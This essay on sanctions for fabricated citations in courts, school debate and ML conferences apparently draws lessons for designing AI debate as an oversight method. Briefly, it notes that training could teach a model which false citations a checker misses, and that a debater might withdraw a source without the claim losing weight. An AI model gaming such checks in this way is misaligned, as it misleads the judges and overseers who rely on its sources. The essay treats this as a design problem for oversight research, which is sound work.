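Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A federal appeals court has held that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite. The side that chose the source must therefore check it first.

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Failla describes a lawyer who skipped that check. In June 2025, Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue, one of several companies that a toy business was suing over trademarks. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases cited in the brief did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words quoted from them.

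Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft. MacMull refused, gave him an extra day to tell the court, and then told the court himself. In August MacMull found another false citation in a new brief. Feldman later said under oath that the first brief had gone through three rounds of AI review and that he had not fully checked its citations himself. He also blamed the price of legal databases, although he could have used them at a bar association library. Failla replied that a lawyer who can't verify a citation shouldn't use it.

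Feldman's defense of the August citation shows why somebody has to settle a challenge. He had cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, with volume and page numbers that led to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet shops. When MacMull pointed this out, Feldman produced a search result for a real case with nearly the same name and insisted that his citation existed. That case had different numbers and was about credit reporting, not the New York consumer law he was discussing. He had meant to cite a different case, which he and other lawyers had already cited correctly in earlier filings.

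Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits of its defense. She also let MacMull claim his fees from Feldman. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* almost certainly reports what happened next. In October 2026, a New York federal judge who had ended a case over AI-generated citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. If this is the same case, the lawyers who uncovered the citations waited about 16 months for the order and had to do extra work to get it.

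The fee award mattered because MacMull was not the plaintiff's lawyer. The default judgment went to the toy business, which had not found the fake citations. In a two-sided AI debate, an opponent who exposes a bad citation benefits when the other side loses, but a third party brought in to check sources would need a separate reward.

### What happens when the opponent misses them

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an appeal in an employment dispute, the California Court of Appeal had to find the fake quotations itself. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were invented. The court fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, for the time it had spent looking for authorities that did not exist.

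The opposing lawyers got none of that money, partly because they had not alerted the court and apparently learned of the problem only when the judges raised it. They had also asked for their fees without submitting a sworn statement of the amount. The court did award their side the ordinary costs of the appeal.

In *Noland*, the court also kept the lawyer's penalty separate from the verdict. The judges said the fakes would have justified dismissing the appeal, but nothing suggested that the client knew about them, so they considered her arguments on the merits and ruled against her. In *Flycatcher*, the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. Failla called the ruling an extraordinary step and justified it by the lawyer's bad faith, repeated offenses and failure to correct them.

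Much like a lawyer's client, an AI debater's assigned answer may be right even if the debater defending it cheats, so the approach in *Noland* is usually better for reaching the truth. The judge can disregard the bad citation and decide on the remaining evidence, and training can penalize the debater separately.

Other courts have gone further and blamed lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. The ABA Journal names a federal court in Mississippi and the federal appeals court in Chicago among them. It also describes a California dispute over custody of a dog, in which one lawyer cited two fake cases and neither the opposing lawyer nor the trial court noticed. An appeals court imposed still stricter penalties in that case in March 2026.

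An opposing lawyer who finds a fake citation may recover fees, while one who misses it may get nothing or face criticism. A penalty for missing fakes gives the opponent a reason to check even when fakes are rare, as long as someone else also checks and can reveal what the opponent missed. For AI debate, that would mean running random audits alongside the opponent's challenges. The drawback is that the honest side has to spend effort checking the other side's work.

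UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel spent on AI fabrications. In a Massachusetts insurance case covered in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the judge capped the fee award at $10,000 and removed the lawyer from the case.

### Charging by the citation and rewarding candor

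Oregon's Court of Appeals has a set schedule of penalties for false citations and invented quotations. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations, for which the schedule set a minimum fine of $16,500. That total is consistent with $500 per citation and $1,000 per quotation. The court reduced the fine to $10,000 because the lawyer had adopted new checking procedures.

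This schedule gives a lawyer a reason to remove every fake citation, as a separate deduction for each bad citation does in a debate. A fixed cap would weaken that reason, because further fakes would add nothing to the penalty once the total reached the cap.

Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes two federal appeals courts on this. One fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received less if she had been more forthcoming. The other fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, but said disclosing their use of AI and apologizing might have reduced the penalty.

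Withdrawing the citation isn't always enough, though. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, another Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a document but left in the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. The judge called this a coverup. The same tactic would work in an AI debate if a debater could withdraw a source without the claim losing any weight. So when a debater withdraws a citation, the judge should see which claims have lost their support.

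### Have sanctions reduced the number of cases?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count, a database of court decisions on AI-invented material. He warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not cover all fake citations in court filings. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of these, 462 were from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by then.

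Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older cases. Vaquill reports a total of 2,184 on 10 October, which means the database grew by 150 in about six weeks. At most 117 of those can be fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 were older. Still, the rapid growth of the previous year seems to have stopped. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a total of 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year.

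Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal hallucination rates have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. It adds that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so each document may take longer to check.

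The penalty figures don't fit a simple deterrence explanation either. Langham (2026) gives these US counts from Charlotin's database.

| Year | Cases | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a penalty fell by half or more just as the number of cases stopped growing. Some of the 2026 cases will probably lead to penalties later, as *Flycatcher* did. Larger fines and news coverage may also have deterred lawyers who never appear in the table. But these numbers are no evidence that a greater chance of punishment caused the decline in cases.

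Many of the people in the database also have no legal career to lose. By Vaquill's count in October, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 158 of the lawyers' entries had a dollar penalty or fee award of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. If a lawyer saves $500 worth of time by skipping the checks, a $3,000 penalty deters only if the chance of paying it is above one in six. Nobody knows the actual chance, because the database doesn't count filings that went unchallenged.

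Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that courts should be required to report their sanctions centrally, because otherwise nobody can tell whether larger sanctions deter fake citations. Those reports would help, but they would leave out the fakes that nobody caught. Random audits of filings would give a better estimate of how common fakes are, and similar audits would be easy to run in an AI debate.

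### A challenge that stops the round

The National Speech and Debate Association, which sets rules for many American school contests, has long had a formal procedure for disputes over evidence. Its manual defines distortion as adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, for example by dropping "not". Evidence counts as nonexistent if the debater can't produce the original source on request, or if the source doesn't contain the material cited. The rules also forbid "clipping", or claiming to have read out a whole passage after skipping parts of it. Debaters also may not attribute to an author a view that the author describes only to reject.

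These definitions cover the existence and quotation checks and a small part of the support check. They also require debaters to produce the sources they cite, so evidence can count as nonexistent even if the source is real. This is harsh but defensible when debaters have had weeks to prepare and know they must bring their sources.

A debater who wants a ruling must clearly state that they are making a formal allegation and name the violation. The judge then stops the round and examines the evidence. If the judge upholds the allegation, the accused team loses the round, and distortion or nonexistent evidence can also lead to disqualification from the tournament. If the judge rejects the allegation, the team that made it loses.

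This resembles a bond equal to the whole round, but how much it discourages a challenge depends on who is ahead. Let *w* be a team's chance of winning if the round continues, and *s* the chance that the judge upholds its allegation. Accusing the other team improves its chance of winning only if

*s* > *w*.

The rule deters a winning team more than a losing one. A team with a 90% chance of winning should challenge a probable fake only if it is more than 90% sure of proving it, while a team that is losing badly risks little by making a weak accusation. In AI debate, a fixed deduction from the training score for a failed accusation would avoid this problem.

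Debaters can also criticize evidence in their speeches without making a formal allegation. The round then continues, and the judge treats the criticism like any other argument. AI debate could make the same distinction. An opponent could argue that a study is weak or unrepresentative without posting a bond, and would need to post one only when asking for a ruling that a source is fabricated or a quotation altered.

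### Conferences that reject the paper

Conferences have no opposing side to look for fake references. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and gain little from looking up every reference. Zhao and colleagues found that preprint moderation and journal publication had caught only a fraction of non-existent references, so a deliberate search adds a check that was mostly missing.

The organizers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected 647 submissions to its 2026 meeting for fabricated references, without relying on the usual peer review. That is roughly 3% of the more than 19,000 papers submitted. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, introduced automated reference checks for its 2026 meeting.

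A conference can't safely reject papers based only on a program's output. A checker that wrongly flags 1.9% of sound references would flag at least one in more than half of honest papers with 40 references. ICLR rejected a far smaller share of papers, so it must have used a more accurate check or required more than one unverified flag to reject a paper.

The count of 647 rejections doesn't show how often the organizers were right. To work that out, one would need to know how many flags human reviewers cleared, how many authors appealed and how many appeals succeeded. Even a low success rate for appeals could mislead if authors had only a few days to respond or didn't know which reference was at fault.

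An appeal over whether a cited source exists should be quick, since the author can usually settle it with a link or a copy of the work. The timing matters more, because an author can answer a mistaken flag in a few minutes if the organizers ask before rejecting the paper, but may have to wait months for another conference if they correct the mistake after reviewing has ended.

### Comparing the three

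| | Courts | School debate | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | The signing lawyer should; other lawyers or the judge often find the fakes | The opposing team, then the judge | Organizers, partly with automated checks |
| Who pays for the search | The finder at first, and sometimes the offender later | Both teams, in preparation and time | The conference |
| What a false accusation costs | No fixed charge, but the accuser's own filing must rest on reasonable inquiry | The accuser loses the round | The author may lose a publication |
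| Known effect | Cases fell in 2026, for unclear reasons | No good measure of whether misuse fell | 647 rejections at ICLR, but no measure of deterrence |

A court can order the side that filed a bad citation to pay the legal fees of the opponent who found it, whereas a fine goes to the court. But the opponent has to pay for the check first and may wait a long time to be repaid, so lawyers with few resources may not check at all. In AI debate, the organizer could shorten the wait by crediting the opponent automatically as soon as a checker upholds the challenge.

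School debate has the strictest rule against false accusations, but it could discourage too many sound ones. Conferences avoid this problem by having organizers with no stake in either side do the search, but an author who is wrongly flagged then bears most of the burden. None of the three settings provides a controlled comparison of different rules for dividing the burden.

### Where AI debaters differ

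A lawyer can lose money, clients and a license, and may dread the publicity, but we have no good reason to assume that a model fears disgrace. A penalty can change a model's later behavior only if the model is trained on it, or sees it during the debate and adjusts its strategy. If training has ended, a penalty after the verdict won't change the model's behavior. A forfeit still changes the verdict, possibly from the right answer to the wrong one.

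Training could also make penalties work better than they do in court. Most people rarely or never face a sanctions rule, and Feldman kept filing false citations even after the judge had warned him. A model in training may face the same rule thousands of times and receive a lower score each time it is caught breaking it. This could teach the model to cite honestly, but it could equally teach it which false citations the checker misses.

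Checking may also be far cheaper for AI debaters. The cheap checker described earlier costs a third of a cent per reference, so looking up all 60 cases in Feldman's first brief would have cost about 20 cents. Much of the $39,000 award probably covers letters, a hearing and the effort to collect, so comparing the two figures would be unfair. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that let anyone check citations against court records.

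Legal citations, however, are unusually easy to check. A volume and page number should lead to one published decision, which is how Failla could show that the citation to *Himmelstein v. Comcast* was wrong. A consultant's traffic survey or a deleted web page can't be looked up this way. For those sources, and for disputes over what a study supports, somebody will still have to read the document, and the rules of an AI debate will have to specify who pays for it.
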